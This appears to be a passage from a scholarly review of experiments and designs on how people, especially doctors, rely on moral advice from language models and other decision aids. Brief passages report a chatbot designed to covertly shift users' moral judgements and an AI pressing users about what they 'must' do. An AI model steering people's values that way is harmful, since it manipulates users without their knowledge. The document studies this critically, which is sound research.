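*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a "reliance certificate" as a partial substitute for a language model's record of right answers. The certificate tests how widely a recommendation holds up by repeating the question, changing details that shouldn't matter (such as the order of the options), adding detail to the case, and moving to broader or related cases. A recommendation gets no warrant if it changes in either of the first two tests, and conditional warrant if it changes only when the case becomes more specific.

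In the girl's case, a recommendation of surgery would have no warrant if it disappeared when someone swapped the two options. It would have conditional warrant if it changed only when the description specified severe bleeding in her brain. A good adviser should respond to such a fact, so the change would not be a fault in the model, and Smit would know to check the scan.

Vardi and Sedoc tested the method on choices between two options. People tended to agree independently on the recommendations with stronger warrant. The association was positive for all seven models and significant for six. But a model with a stable prejudice could pass every test, and agreement among people is evidence of a right answer only if those people are reliable. The certificate can give Smit a reason to disregard an unstable recommendation, but Smit still needs other support for a stable one.

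The table compares what a user of each design would be deferring to.

| Design | Whose judgement the output carries | What the user can contest | What would justify deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules learned from principles and verdicts | The designers who chose the duties and the ethicists who judged the training cases | A condition in the rule, a missing duty, her own scoring of the case | Independent ethicists who have good reasons for their verdicts and agree with the rule on new cases |
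| Weighted moral theories | Whoever set the credences and put the theories on one scale | The credences, the scale, the choice of theories | A good argument for those credences and that scale |
| Retrieved cases | The board that decided the cases and the people who built the library and the search | Whether a case fits, whether its ruling was right | A reliable board, a balanced library and a precedent whose reasons apply |
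| Weights learned from textbook cases | Casebook authors and the team that labelled the cases | The facts entered, the weight of each principle | A close match with the labels on new cases, and grounds for trusting the labels |
| Recorded choices of experts | The experts in the pool and the people who chose the factors | Who is in the pool, what the factors omit, how she described the patient | Accurate prediction of experts who are reliable and sufficiently independent |
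| Language models | An unknown mixture of writers, raters and developers | The facts and reasons in the reply, the wording of her question | Stable recommendations that match the judgements of a group worth following |

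## Experiments on how far people follow moral advice from machines

People may follow a system whether or not it gives them good reason to. One early experiment on this used answers from ChatGPT. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT was released, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. The questions differed only in wording, but ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

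Participants read one of these exchanges and then judged the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge to his death to block its path. In the results, published in 2023, 63% of those who had read advice in favour of the sacrifice thought it right to push him, compared with 25% of those who had read advice against it. When the researchers credited the advice to a moral adviser without mentioning ChatGPT, the figures were 72% and 17%.

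Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether people followed ChatGPT's advice because it argued well. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, they repeated the experiment but cut the arguments from half of the texts, leaving only the recommendation. They preregistered the study, fixing their plan in advance, and analysed responses from 1,269 people from a US online panel. The table shows how many of them thought it right to push the stranger.

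| Who the advice came from, according to the text | Advised to push, with reasons | Advised to push, no reasons | Advised against, with reasons | Advised against, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 77% | 27% | 23% |
| A moral adviser | 75% | 78% | 18% | 19% |

Giving reasons for the advice made no significant difference under either name. When the advice was attributed to ChatGPT, the gap between the two recommendations was 43 percentage points with reasons and 54 without.

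Every participant received advice, so the experiment shows how much judgments differed between the two recommendations, but not how much each recommendation changed them. In other studies, most people think it wrong to push the stranger. If fewer than half of these participants would have approved without advice, ChatGPT's reasoned advice to push raised approval by more than 20 points. The figures also exclude participants who could not say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. This probably removed people who had skimmed the text, so the advice may influence ordinary readers less.

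### Advice as a way out

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow advice to escape the distress of choosing between two bad outcomes. Any recommendation ends that distress easily, and people then find a justification for having followed it.

Their evidence for the second step comes from ratings participants gave after deciding. Among those who followed advice with reasons, people who thought it came from ChatGPT rated their adviser's moral authority lower than people who thought it came from a moral adviser (2.8 compared with 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they found the same text more plausible (4.3 compared with 3.8). Krügel and colleagues interpret this to mean that the followers knew a chatbot has no moral authority, so they told themselves that its advice made sense.

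But the ratings have a simpler explanation. People who expect little from a chatbot may be pleasantly surprised by a sensible paragraph and rate it highly even if they have nothing to justify. The experiment also did not measure whether participants felt distress or whether the advice relieved it. The published version, *Justification optional* (2026), makes the weaker claim that advice "might" offer an easy way out.

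It would be useful to add a group told that a coin toss had produced the recommendation. If people want only relief, they should follow the coin too. If they ignored the coin, those who follow ChatGPT would have to be treating its recommendation as at least weak evidence.

### Everyday dilemmas

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies of everyday moral dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then discovers that it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for the altruistic option (keeping the promise) and four for the selfish one.

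In the first study, 189 British adults each read six such dilemmas with advice. Some believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. All participants answered on a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic). After selfish advice, people answered 13 to 15 points closer to the selfish end than after altruistic advice.

The name on the advice had no significant effect, even though participants rated Shields as the more reliable adviser. But a typical group had fewer than 50 people, so the study could easily have missed an effect. The published figures are compatible with the name raising or lowering the effect of the advice by roughly 10 points, which is most of the advice's total effect.

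The second study tested whether an adviser's track record matters. The 490 participants first answered either the laptop dilemma or one about selling a used car. They then asked their own questions of "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be either useful or useless. One participant with lazy teammates got advice from the useless version to try interpretive dance and buy three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated the useless version's advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the useful version. Finally, everyone answered the original dilemma again after reading advice that GPT-4o had written for the first study. The average changes below are calculated from the published coefficients, and positive numbers mean movement towards altruism.

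| Earlier answers from AdviceAI | After altruistic advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6 | −18 |
| Useless | +11 | −18 |

Giving useless answers did not make the adviser less persuasive. The selfish advice influenced people equally in both groups. The altruistic advice influenced them slightly more after the useless answers, but that difference could be due to chance.

But participants may have changed their minds about AdviceAI as well as about the laptop. After reading its sensible final answer, the group that had received nonsense raised its rating of the adviser's quality from −33 to about 1. Some may have concluded that the program had started working properly. A record of advice that sounded sensible but turned out badly might damage trust for longer, because another sensible-sounding answer would not restore it.

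### Good reasons, bad reasons and none

In the third study, 663 people used the useful version of AdviceAI and then read selfish advice in one of three forms. One group saw the original advice with its reasons. Another saw a recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, to keep the length similar. The rest saw absurd reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

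A recommendation without reasons moved people 7 points towards the selfish option, while one with absurd reasons moved them 7 points away from it. The original reasons did not persuade significantly more people than the recommendation alone. Landes and colleagues had not predicted that the absurd reasons would backfire, and they advise caution about that result.

Landes and colleagues tested whether people defer to the system or reflect on its advice. They expected the advice to have less influence after the system had produced nonsense if people deferred because they thought well of it, and less influence without reasons if people weighed those reasons. Neither change reduced the advice's influence, so they conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if nothing looks wrong, adopt it because the system recommended it.

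This is the best evidence so far that people defer to moral advice from machines, but it doesn't establish whether giving reasons makes the advice more persuasive. The published averages imply that advice with reasons moved people by about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation. That three-point difference could be chance, but by a rough calculation the data are also compatible with reasons adding 7 points, which would double the effect of the bare recommendation.

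A recommendation given without reasons can also lead people to reconsider the decision themselves. A participant who read "sell it online" could see without an explanation that $300 is more than $200, and could have decided that the money mattered more than she had thought. She would then resemble Bakker, who looked at the scan again after reading the output, but the experiment would count her as deferring, like Smit. The footbridge study has the same problem, since everyone can see that five lives are more than one.

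A stricter test would use a reason that participants could not supply themselves. The advice might include the fact that the uncle had turned down another laptop because he was relying on the promise. If this advice shifted people's judgments no more than a recommendation with no reason given, it would be hard to argue that they were weighing reasons.

People may not know why they changed their answers, so their own explanations are inconclusive. Participants mostly denied that the recommendation itself was a reason to change. The group that read good reasons reported more rethinking than the group that read none, but did not change its answers significantly more.

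It is also unclear how carefully participants checked the reasons. The bad ones involved alien abductions and fortune-telling squirrels, which take very little scrutiny to reject. Bad moral advice in real life is more likely to sound like the text that participants accepted.

### Advice to follow the rules

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, included a group without advice, which neither of these projects did. In the first of its four studies, 1,168 people, mostly students, each decided up to nine dilemmas. The advice came with a short explanation and favoured either the utilitarian option, which produces the best overall result, or the deontological one, which respects a moral rule. Each participant who received advice believed that it all came from the same source, either an AI or a human expert.

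In the statistical model, the chance of a rule-respecting choice in a typical dilemma was 42% without advice. Advice to respect the rule raised that chance to 56% when the advice seemed to come from an AI and 57% when it seemed to come from a person. With utilitarian advice, the chances were 42% and 44% respectively, so this advice had no detectable effect.

These effects are much smaller than those in the footbridge dilemma. Participants' decisions matched the AI's advice 55% of the time. The advised option was chosen at random, so someone who ignored the advice would still have matched it about half the time. A 55% match is what we would expect if people followed the advice in one decision out of ten and ignored it in the rest.

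Wolff suggests that explaining utilitarian advice may weaken its effect, because the explanation draws attention to the person who will be harmed. The footbridge experiment tested almost the same idea. After reading advice that argued for pushing the stranger, 70% to 75% of participants approved of doing so. Removing the argument raised approval by only 3 to 7 points, which could be chance. How firmly the advice is worded may matter more. Wolff phrased the advice as tentative suggestions, while Krügel and colleagues chose ChatGPT answers that contained a clear recommendation.

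The result is also hard to interpret because the analysis pools very different choices. Wolff dropped one dilemma on which more than 90% of people agreed. Two of the remaining eight, one about taking a train or a bus and one about a scenic route, are not moral dilemmas by the dissertation's own classification. It is unclear what respecting a moral rule would mean in those two cases.

Varying the difficulty allowed a test of the escape explanation, which implies that people should follow advice more often when a choice is more painful. Instead, participants followed advice about equally often in the non-moral choices and in the high-conflict dilemmas about killing. It is unclear whether advice brought relief, because the dissertation's results section reports that advice made the hardest decisions feel harder, while its discussion reports the opposite.

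The other three studies support the finding that people respond to moral advice whichever adviser it seems to come from. In everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and selfish advice changed decisions. When an AI and a person gave conflicting advice, participants showed no consistent preference for either. In the last study, people decided before receiving advice, and they changed their minds much more often when the advice contradicted their initial decision.

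Advice may still influence people slightly more when it carries a human name. In the 2023 footbridge study and in both halves of its successor, the gap between the two recommendations was 5 to 17 points wider for the moral adviser than for ChatGPT. Wolff's first study found no such difference. In all three projects, a language model also wrote the "human" advice, so the comparisons tested only the effect of the name, and a real philosopher might have been more or less persuasive.

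### Two weeks later

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed eight of them, four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a control agent. Ratings moved in the intended direction, towards greater strictness or leniency, after the conversations with the chatbot, and did not change after the control conversations. The effects were large, at 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and ranged from 1.0 to 2.1 two weeks later. This persistence matters because a person who adopts a view only to escape a dilemma would have little reason to keep it.

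The increase may not mean that people moved further. This measure divides the average change by how much the changes vary, so it also rises if participants' changes become more alike. Still, the shift evidently lasted, which fits poorly with the idea that people took the advice only to get the question over with. They may, however, have remembered their last answer and repeated it.

The participants did not realise that the chatbot was designed to persuade them, and they found it no more convincing than the control agent. The study had only 53 participants, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of its result. Unlike an honest adviser, the chatbot was also built to move people towards a chosen view, although a hospital's instructions could unintentionally make a language model do something similar.

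### Why people who distrust machines still follow them

People could object to a machine making a moral decision and still follow its advice, which may explain why other research seems to point the opposite way. Landes and colleagues cite Bigman and Gray's 2018 article, *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, as evidence that people are sceptical of moral advice from AI in the abstract. Yet a father could be horrified at the idea of a computer deciding whether his daughter has surgery and still be swayed by what it recommends.

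The AI's role does affect what people will accept. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) asked 302 people about AI either in moral decision-making or in moral compliance, where it upholds existing standards. The average preference for AI was 47 for compliance and 34 for decision-making. When asked for their reasons, 52% of the decision-making group and 33% of the compliance group said that moral situations need a human because they are emotional, subjective or complex. Park and colleagues found a large rise in refusals when they asked people about letting an AI act rather than consulting it. They used the same six tasks for both questions, so a change of task can't explain the rise.

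People also distrust machines that only give advice. Myers and Everett (2025) found that people trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones even when the advice was identical. They also found that people distrust utilitarian advisers and expect artificial ones to be utilitarian, so people may trust a machine less even before it gives any advice.

In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) asked online participants to judge an adviser in someone else's dilemma. A runaway mine train will kill four miners unless a repairman diverts it, in which case it will kill one. The repairman asks his assistant, who is either a person or a robot, what to do. After exclusions, each of the story's four versions had 71 to 77 readers.

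Readers assigned more blame to robots than to people, especially for recommending that the repairman do nothing (5.3 compared with 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 10). They also trusted the robot less as a moral agent (3.7 out of 7 compared with 4.5), but did not consider it less capable overall. Starr and colleagues had excluded the 39% of people in the robot groups who rejected the idea that a robot can deserve blame.

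Diverting the train is the utilitarian choice, and readers trusted advisers who recommended it more than those who recommended doing nothing. This seems to contradict Myers and Everett. The difference may be due to how the victim dies. The lone miner's death is a side effect of saving the others, while the stranger on the bridge dies because someone uses his body to stop the train. People may accept advice based on how many lives it saves but distrust advisers who would use a person this way.

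The readers of the mine story had no decision to make, so the experiment did not test whether their distrust would keep them from following a recommendation. Landes and colleagues measured both trust and reliance. Participants thought less of ChatGPT than of the philosopher but did not follow its advice significantly less.

Distrust may have more influence on whether people ask for advice than on whether they follow it. The experiments gave everyone advice, including people who would never have sought it. Among Park and colleagues' participants, 17% of those with the strongest value preferences chose no AI adviser when offered a consultation, compared with 5% of those with the weakest. A hospital system that displays its output automatically would remove that choice. Visser, who may not trust the system and would not have consulted it, would still see its number.

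### Rating advice highly is not following it

Some of the most favourable results for machines come from studies that ask people to rate moral advice. Aharoni and colleagues (2024) found that US adults who did not know the source rated a language model's moral evaluations higher than people's on almost every dimension. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people rated a language model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's.

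These studies measure perceived moral expertise, or how much an adviser seems to know about right and wrong. The ratings don't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind, because a reader can admire a well-balanced answer in an advice column and still keep her earlier beliefs.

In these experiments, the advice people rated more highly did not always influence them more. In the footbridge study, participants found advice with reasons clearly more plausible than advice without, but followed both equally. In the first study by Landes and colleagues, participants rated the quality of altruistic advice at 79 out of 100 and selfish advice at 39. In their second study, selfish advice moved participants by an average of 22 points, compared with 15 for altruistic advice, counting movement in either direction.

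People's starting positions may partly explain that last comparison. They started well towards the altruistic end, at about 25 on average in the third study, so they had three times as much room to move towards the selfish end. Selfish advice may also work as permission, since someone who secretly wants the extra $100 may welcome an argument for taking it even if they think the argument is poor.

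Ratings do sometimes predict behaviour. Wolff found that people were more likely to revise a decision if they considered the advice helpful. But if they rated the advice after revising, they may have called it helpful because they had followed it, which is the self-justification that Krügel and colleagues describe. Collecting ratings before people decide whether to revise would help, but it would also make them think harder about the advice.

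Readers' approval is weak evidence that language models give more thoughtful answers than experts, since the readers could be wrong. Developers also train many language models partly on people's approval, so high ratings may partly show that the training worked. Highly rated advice may still be good, and if it is more thoughtful than what experts offer, people might do well to follow it.

### Lay people and imaginary choices

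Nearly all the participants in these experiments were lay people, recruited online or at a university, and they decided hypothetical cases with no real consequences. It is hard to say whether this makes deference look stronger or weaker than it would be in real decisions. People may follow a recommendation carelessly when nothing depends on it, but they may also rely more on advice when a real decision frightens them. Landes and colleagues think deference could be stronger in medical dilemmas, where the details are complex and the outcome is uncertain.

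Krügel and colleagues hope that ethical literacy would protect people, since those with firm convictions should need advice less. On that view, a neonatologist who has made such decisions for years would be harder to sway than a student. Park and colleagues' participants with strong values refused more often, which offers some support. Wolff's results point slightly the other way, because people who scored higher on a wisdom questionnaire followed advice more often. However, the model containing that score explained only about 0.1% of the variation in advice-following, so it is almost no use for predicting what any particular person will do.

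The advisers were also very similar. Krügel, Landes and Wolff all used text from a version of ChatGPT or the model behind it, and varied the name, the recommendation or the reasons. They did not compare a language model with a program that applies written rules, retrieves precedents or reports what share of experts would choose surgery. Removing the reasons from a paragraph comes closest to such a comparison, but "sell it online" without reasons is still different from "80% of experts would sell it online", so the experiments can't show whether people would be more or less likely to follow the percentage.

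## How rules, cases, weights and questions change reliance

The advice "80% of experts would recommend surgery" may affect a doctor differently from "recommend surgery", even when both lead her to operate. Few experiments on moral decisions have compared forms of advice like these. Krügel and colleagues and Landes and colleagues varied only whether advice came with reasons, and adding reasons did not significantly increase acceptance.

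*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggests that showing people an AI's reasoning can change how much they conform to its answers. It compared three groups of about 40 people who judged moral dilemmas. One group saw an AI's answers, another also saw its reasoning, and the third was influenced by other people. Conformity differed by 0.8 standard deviations between the two AI groups, but did not differ significantly between the group that saw the AI's reasoning and the group influenced by people. Seeing the reasoning may therefore make people respond to an AI more as they would to a person, although a study with groups this small could miss a moderate difference between those last two groups.

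Most comparisons of rules, cases and percentages use decisions that have a right answer, such as how much insulin to take. Applying their results to moral decisions is an inference that is safer for some results than for others.

### Rules and examples

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked volunteers without diabetes to imagine that they had it and to choose between a higher and a lower insulin dose than usual. A program advised them based on facts such as planned exercise and the temperature. One group also read the rule behind the advice, including what would have changed the advice. Another group also read about a similar past situation in which the same advice had proved correct, and a different one in which the opposite advice had proved correct. A third group got only the advice.

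Forty-five people took part, 15 in each group. In 18 practice rounds they found out after each decision whether they had been right, so they could learn that the program was wrong a third of the time. They then made 30 more decisions with its help. Both kinds of explanation led people to follow the advice more often than advice alone did, but neither made their decisions significantly more accurate.

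This combination means that people also followed more wrong advice. Suppose a woman receives 20 correct and 10 wrong recommendations. Without explanations, she follows 18 correct ones and 4 wrong ones. She makes 24 good decisions, counting the 6 wrong recommendations she rejects. With explanations, she follows all 20 correct ones and 6 wrong ones, which again gives 24 good decisions. She has followed four more recommendations, and two of them were wrong. Whenever people follow more advice and their accuracy does not change, half of the additional advice they follow is wrong. In the experiment, accuracy rose slightly with explanations, though this could be chance, so the true share may be below half.

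The evidence that examples led people to follow the advice more often was clearer than the evidence for rules, but the difference between examples and rules was not significant. The effect of rules was barely significant, and excluding one person who had followed a third of the advice affected that result.

In a separate experiment with 45 other people, van der Waa and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people understand the program. Those who had read rules were better at identifying the fact that had decided the advice. They also felt they understood the program better, but they could not predict its advice in new situations any better than the others. People's sense of how well they understood the program was unrelated to their performance.

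A doctor who reads the rule behind a MedEthEx recommendation could easily have the same false sense of understanding. But moral rules may be more informative than the insulin rules. Several participants complained that they did not know why an insulin rule held. A moral rule such as "Try again, because her refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would harm her" includes at least part of the reason, and a doctor can disagree with that reason.

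The result for examples is harder to apply to precedents. The insulin program showed one example from each side, but both supported its recommendation, since the second only showed how different the situation would have to be for the opposite advice to be right. Showing an engineer the closest ruling on each side of her dilemma therefore may not protect her from one-sided advice. SIROCCO, however, retrieves cases without recommending anything, so the insulin experiment does not show how people would use its cases.

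### How people judge an explanation by comparison

Parents may respond to a case differently from the doctor who uses it to make a decision. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) studied how fair people find automated decisions. British adults read about people a computer had turned down, for example for a loan. The explanation gave how much each fact influenced the decision, what change would have reversed it, statistics about similar groups, or the most similar past case. In one story, an insurer refused Sarah its cheapest premium and told her about Claire, a driver with a similar record who had an accident the following year.

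When 65 people compared four explanations of the same decision, the one citing a similar case did worst overall. It made the process seem less fair, and the facts used seem less appropriate, than an explanation of what would have reversed the decision. It sometimes did worse than the other two as well. In a larger study, 325 people each saw only one kind of explanation or none, and most of these differences disappeared. A hospital with one advice system would resemble the larger study, unless the surgeon and the neonatologist explained the decision to the parents in different ways.

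The insurer has a statistical reason to expect an accident from Sarah because Claire had one, but Sarah can reply that she is not Claire. One participant made the same objection to a story about two employees. A moral precedent can answer the objection if the reason behind it also applies to the new case. The wiring ruling bears on the rusting balconies because people could be hurt in both buildings, not because similar engineers tend to behave alike. A doctor who tells parents only that a similar baby had surgery last year is giving them a statistical reason, like the insurer's. She would also have to explain why surgery was right for that baby.

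Statistics drew a similar objection, with one participant calling them "simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Parents might feel the same about BAIT's 80%, even though it is a percentage of doctors, not of babies like theirs. These studies asked people who had no decision to make whether decisions seemed fair, so they can't show which explanation would make a doctor rely more on a system.

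### Showing what each fact contributed

BAIT's green and red marks are a common type of explanation, which shows how much each fact contributed to an output. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) tested this type on two tasks, predicting people's incomes and classifying biographies. These explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, and their decisions were no more accurate than decisions made without AI. People who saw examples instead were significantly more accurate than people without AI on the biographies, and nearly so on the incomes.

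Examples did not significantly improve accuracy in the insulin experiment, perhaps because the comparison group also received advice, just without an explanation. In the income and biography tasks, the comparison group had no AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the AI's predictions rather than the examples.

A coloured display may also increase trust for reasons unrelated to what the colours mean. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) summarises an experiment by Lai and Tan that compared ways of presenting a prediction, some of which included a heatmap colouring the parts of the input that influenced the prediction. Trust and performance were both higher when people saw a prediction with a random heatmap than when they saw the prediction alone. The random colours contained no information about the prediction, but they could have improved performance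 by making people follow a mostly accurate system more often.

Researchers could check whether doctors read BAIT's colours by reversing one in a test case, for example by marking a good brain scan as a reason against surgery. A doctor using the display should find this puzzling. If few doctors noticed, the colours would be making the percentage look well founded without helping anyone examine it.

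Explanations in ordinary language can have the same effect as colours. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions significantly more often when the predictions came with a neutrally worded explanation, but they were no more accurate. The increase was small, but it is still a reason for caution because language models usually give moral advice in calm, balanced paragraphs.

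### Percentages and divided experts

Many systems display a confidence score, a percentage that estimates how likely their answer is to be correct. In principle, this can help users decide how far to rely on the system. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) describes conflicting findings about these scores. In one study, high scores made people more willing to rely on a prediction. In another, people followed a recommendation even when they knew its score was low.

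People can adjust their reliance on advice well when they see how it turns out. Solans and colleagues had more than 400 people play an online game about drilling for oil, most of them with a program that suggested where to drill. The players relied more on accurate versions of the program than on inaccurate ones, and generally neither followed it blindly nor ignored it. Their behaviour reflected the program's accuracy better than their answers to a later survey did.

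But the players learned after each of 75 drillings how much oil they had struck. Neonatologists decide about far fewer babies, and they can't tell from the outcome whether a decision was right. Without that feedback they have to depend more on what the screen shows, so it matters whether they understand it. A doctor who mistakes BAIT's 80% for a confidence score will think surgery has an 80% chance of being the right choice.

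There seems to be no direct test of how doctors respond to a split among experts. Researchers could easily run one by describing the same baby to three groups of doctors, telling the first that the system recommends surgery, the second that 55% of experts would operate, and the third that 95% would. If doctors take the split into account, many more of them should choose surgery at 95% than at 55%. If the two groups chose it equally often, they would be treating any majority as a verdict. Doctors who saw 55% might also go with their first inclination, since at least 45% of experts would agree with them either way. They would then rely on the system less, without necessarily thinking more carefully about the baby.

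Any display can also draw attention away from the patient. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty with explanations of its verdict and with no explanation. People who used the explanations more often to reach their decisions tended to trust the AI more, while those who used the evidence itself more often tended to trust it less. The link with explanations was weak, with trust accounting for about 7% of the variation in how often people used them. It also doesn't show whether explanations create trust or whether people who already trust the system are more willing to use them.

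### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also change when users see the advice. A cognitive forcing design is meant to make users think before they accept a recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. One design required a decision before the AI's suggestion appeared, another made people wait for the suggestion, and the third showed it only on request.

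Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a hospital that chose its system by asking staff which version they liked would probably pick one that does little to reduce over-reliance. People who enjoy demanding thinking also benefited more than others. The designs take extra time because users must wait or make the same decision twice.

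In moral decisions, forming a view first doesn't seem to protect people strongly from the influence of advice. When Landes and colleagues had people answer a dilemma before reading advice on it, the advice still changed their answers considerably. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't answered first, so answering early may still offer some protection.

Deciding first may help less here because someone who disagrees with an AI about whether to keep a promise to an uncle may have no further fact to check, whereas someone who disagrees with it about carbohydrates has a reason to look at the meal again. Smit does have the brain scan, so deciding first could help her if the system then prompted her to check the disputed evidence.

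People who become better at resisting wrong advice may also start to resist good advice. Suppose that deciding before they see the recommendation leads doctors to reject five more wrong recommendations and eight more right ones in every hundred. They would make three more mistakes, even though their over-reliance had fallen. Nobody could do this calculation for the choice between surgery and comfort care without first settling which recommendations were right.

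### An adviser that asks questions

A system could also give no verdict. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers have proposed a Socratic assistant, which *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) describes as supporting users' own deliberation by giving them the moral considerations they need. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), Lara argues that AI could be more effective than human teaching at improving people morally only if it strengthened their ability to decide reflectively for themselves.

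*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) defends the same design by distinguishing two ways of learning from someone. A woman can learn that it is raining because a friend tells her, or because he points to the window and she looks. In the first case she defers to him. In the second he "inspires" her, in the paper's terminology, and what she learns no longer depends on his reliability. Smit deferred to the 80% figure, while it inspired Bakker to look at the scan again.

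This difference matters for language models because their reliability on moral questions is hard to establish. A person can learn even from a source that doesn't know what it is talking about. In another of their examples, a biologist notices a real mistake in her statistics after a colleague makes his usual joke that she got them wrong. Similarly, a doctor can benefit from a question a model generates without trusting the model.

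*AI Moral Enhancement* criticises the opposite design, an oracle that reliably gives the right answers, because this design presupposes that people already know many things they are still working out.

Suppose Smit tells a system that the girl with NEC has a good brain scan, that the parents are unsure, and that Smit herself leans towards comfort care. A system that gives verdicts replies that surgery is better because the outlook for the girl's brain is good. Smit can agree or disagree without discussing it further.

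A Socratic adviser instead asks Smit what weighs most heavily against an operation. She answers that the girl would go through months of treatment and might still be severely disabled. The system asks how likely severe disability is with this scan. Smit realises that she has been thinking of a boy she treated last year, whose scan was much worse. The system then asks whether the months of treatment would be reason enough on their own to let the girl die. Smit isn't sure. She also notices that she has never asked the parents what they fear most, and goes to talk to them.

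Smit leaves without a recommendation, but she has corrected a mistake and can explain what she still has to decide. The exchange went well because the questions happened to lead her to that mistake. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* objects that Lara and Deckers do not specify what patterns of reasoning their assistant should follow. Without that, there is little reason to expect it to ask good questions every time.

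Questions also can't supply everything Smit lacks. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai accept that what people learn through inspiration is limited by their own knowledge, abilities and patience. If Smit underestimates how well children live with a disability, she may only repeat that estimate when asked about it. She needs information from families or research, so she has to rely on someone else.

The two designs also have different aims. A hospital wants skilled doctors, but its first duty is to the girl. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai want advisers to make people morally better, above all in their motives. They worry that users who merely follow advice will lose moral skills, as drivers who depend on GPS lose their sense of direction, and will be no better at making decisions without the system.

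### Questions can steer too

The system's questions tested only Smit's reasons for comfort care, not the case for surgery. If the system had started by asking how many operations the girl might need, Smit could have left more convinced that comfort care was right. A recommendation at least makes the preferred option explicit.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* showed that conversation can steer people without their noticing, although the chatbot did not change how people thought wrongdoers should be punished. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people talked with either a language model or another person about whether to act for others' benefit, and neither conversation partner changed what they did when the decision had real incentives. People's stated moral views may be easier to steer than their actions. Neither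 experiment used a Socratic adviser, so they don't show how strongly questions alone would steer people.

Conversation doesn't make an adviser Socratic, either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real exchanges in which an AI told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating and careers. The users kept asking for its approval and often adopted its standards. A Socratic system would have to resist requests for approval, and users might then turn to one that gave it. Some might welcome the challenge, since the volunteers studied by Park and colleagues most often chose to consult the adviser that argued against the decision their values favoured.

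A designer could reduce steering by matching every question about one option with a similar question about the other. Researchers could check the result by giving two groups of doctors the same case with the questions in opposite orders. If the groups made different recommendations, the order would be influencing them. This check would not reveal missing topics, so someone still has to decide whether to include questions about the girl's brothers and sisters, just as someone had to choose the 14 factors in the newborn pilot.

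### When there is no time to talk

A baby with necrotizing enterocolitis may need surgery within hours, which usually leaves the doctor time to spend ten minutes answering a computer's questions. That may still be a poor use of the time if the parents are waiting to speak to the doctor. A team resuscitating a newborn in the delivery room can't stop to answer questions at all.

Doctors could hold these conversations in advance, using past or invented cases. This would suit Lara's aim, because the questions are meant to strengthen judgement that a doctor can later use without the system. But practice can't prepare a doctor for every combination of facts. At three in the morning a percentage is quicker to use, and if the experts behind it are reliable, deferring to them may be better for the baby than rushed reflection.

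A hospital could then ask the doctor the questions the next day. Her answers would come too late to change the decision, and she might defend it instead of examining it. But they would show her colleagues whether she could explain the recommendation without mentioning the percentage. If she couldn't, the case would be a good one to discuss before the next baby arrives.

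## What is known about professionals as users

Most participants in the experiments on moral advice were lay people judging invented dilemmas. Unlike professionals, they did not have to face the people affected by their decisions or justify those decisions to a superior. Evidence about professionals comes mainly from questionnaires and interviews.

### What German doctors think of a preference predictor

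For *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, researchers at Hannover Medical School surveyed 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists, who often treat patients unable to decide for themselves. The doctors first read about a program that a hospital might have in a few years. It would use medical records to predict what such a patient would want when there is no valid advance directive and the patient's wishes are largely unknown. They then rated statements about the program and about human ethics services on a five-point scale.

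A doctor would need less trust to use this program than to use BAIT or METHAD. It predicts what a patient would choose, which is a factual question, and doctors are obliged to respect her wishes in a way they are not obliged to respect other doctors' opinions. A doctor who welcomed the predictor might still object to a program that recommended surgery.

The researchers describe the doctors as hesitant. They welcomed some aspects of the program and did not reject it, but they thought more highly of human ethics services. More than 70% fully agreed that they wanted to be able to trace how the program reached its result. Nearly all the doctors also described opportunities or risks in their own words, and the table shows the most common themes.

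| Hope | Answers | Fear | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster decisions | 122 | Dehumanised decisions | 146 |
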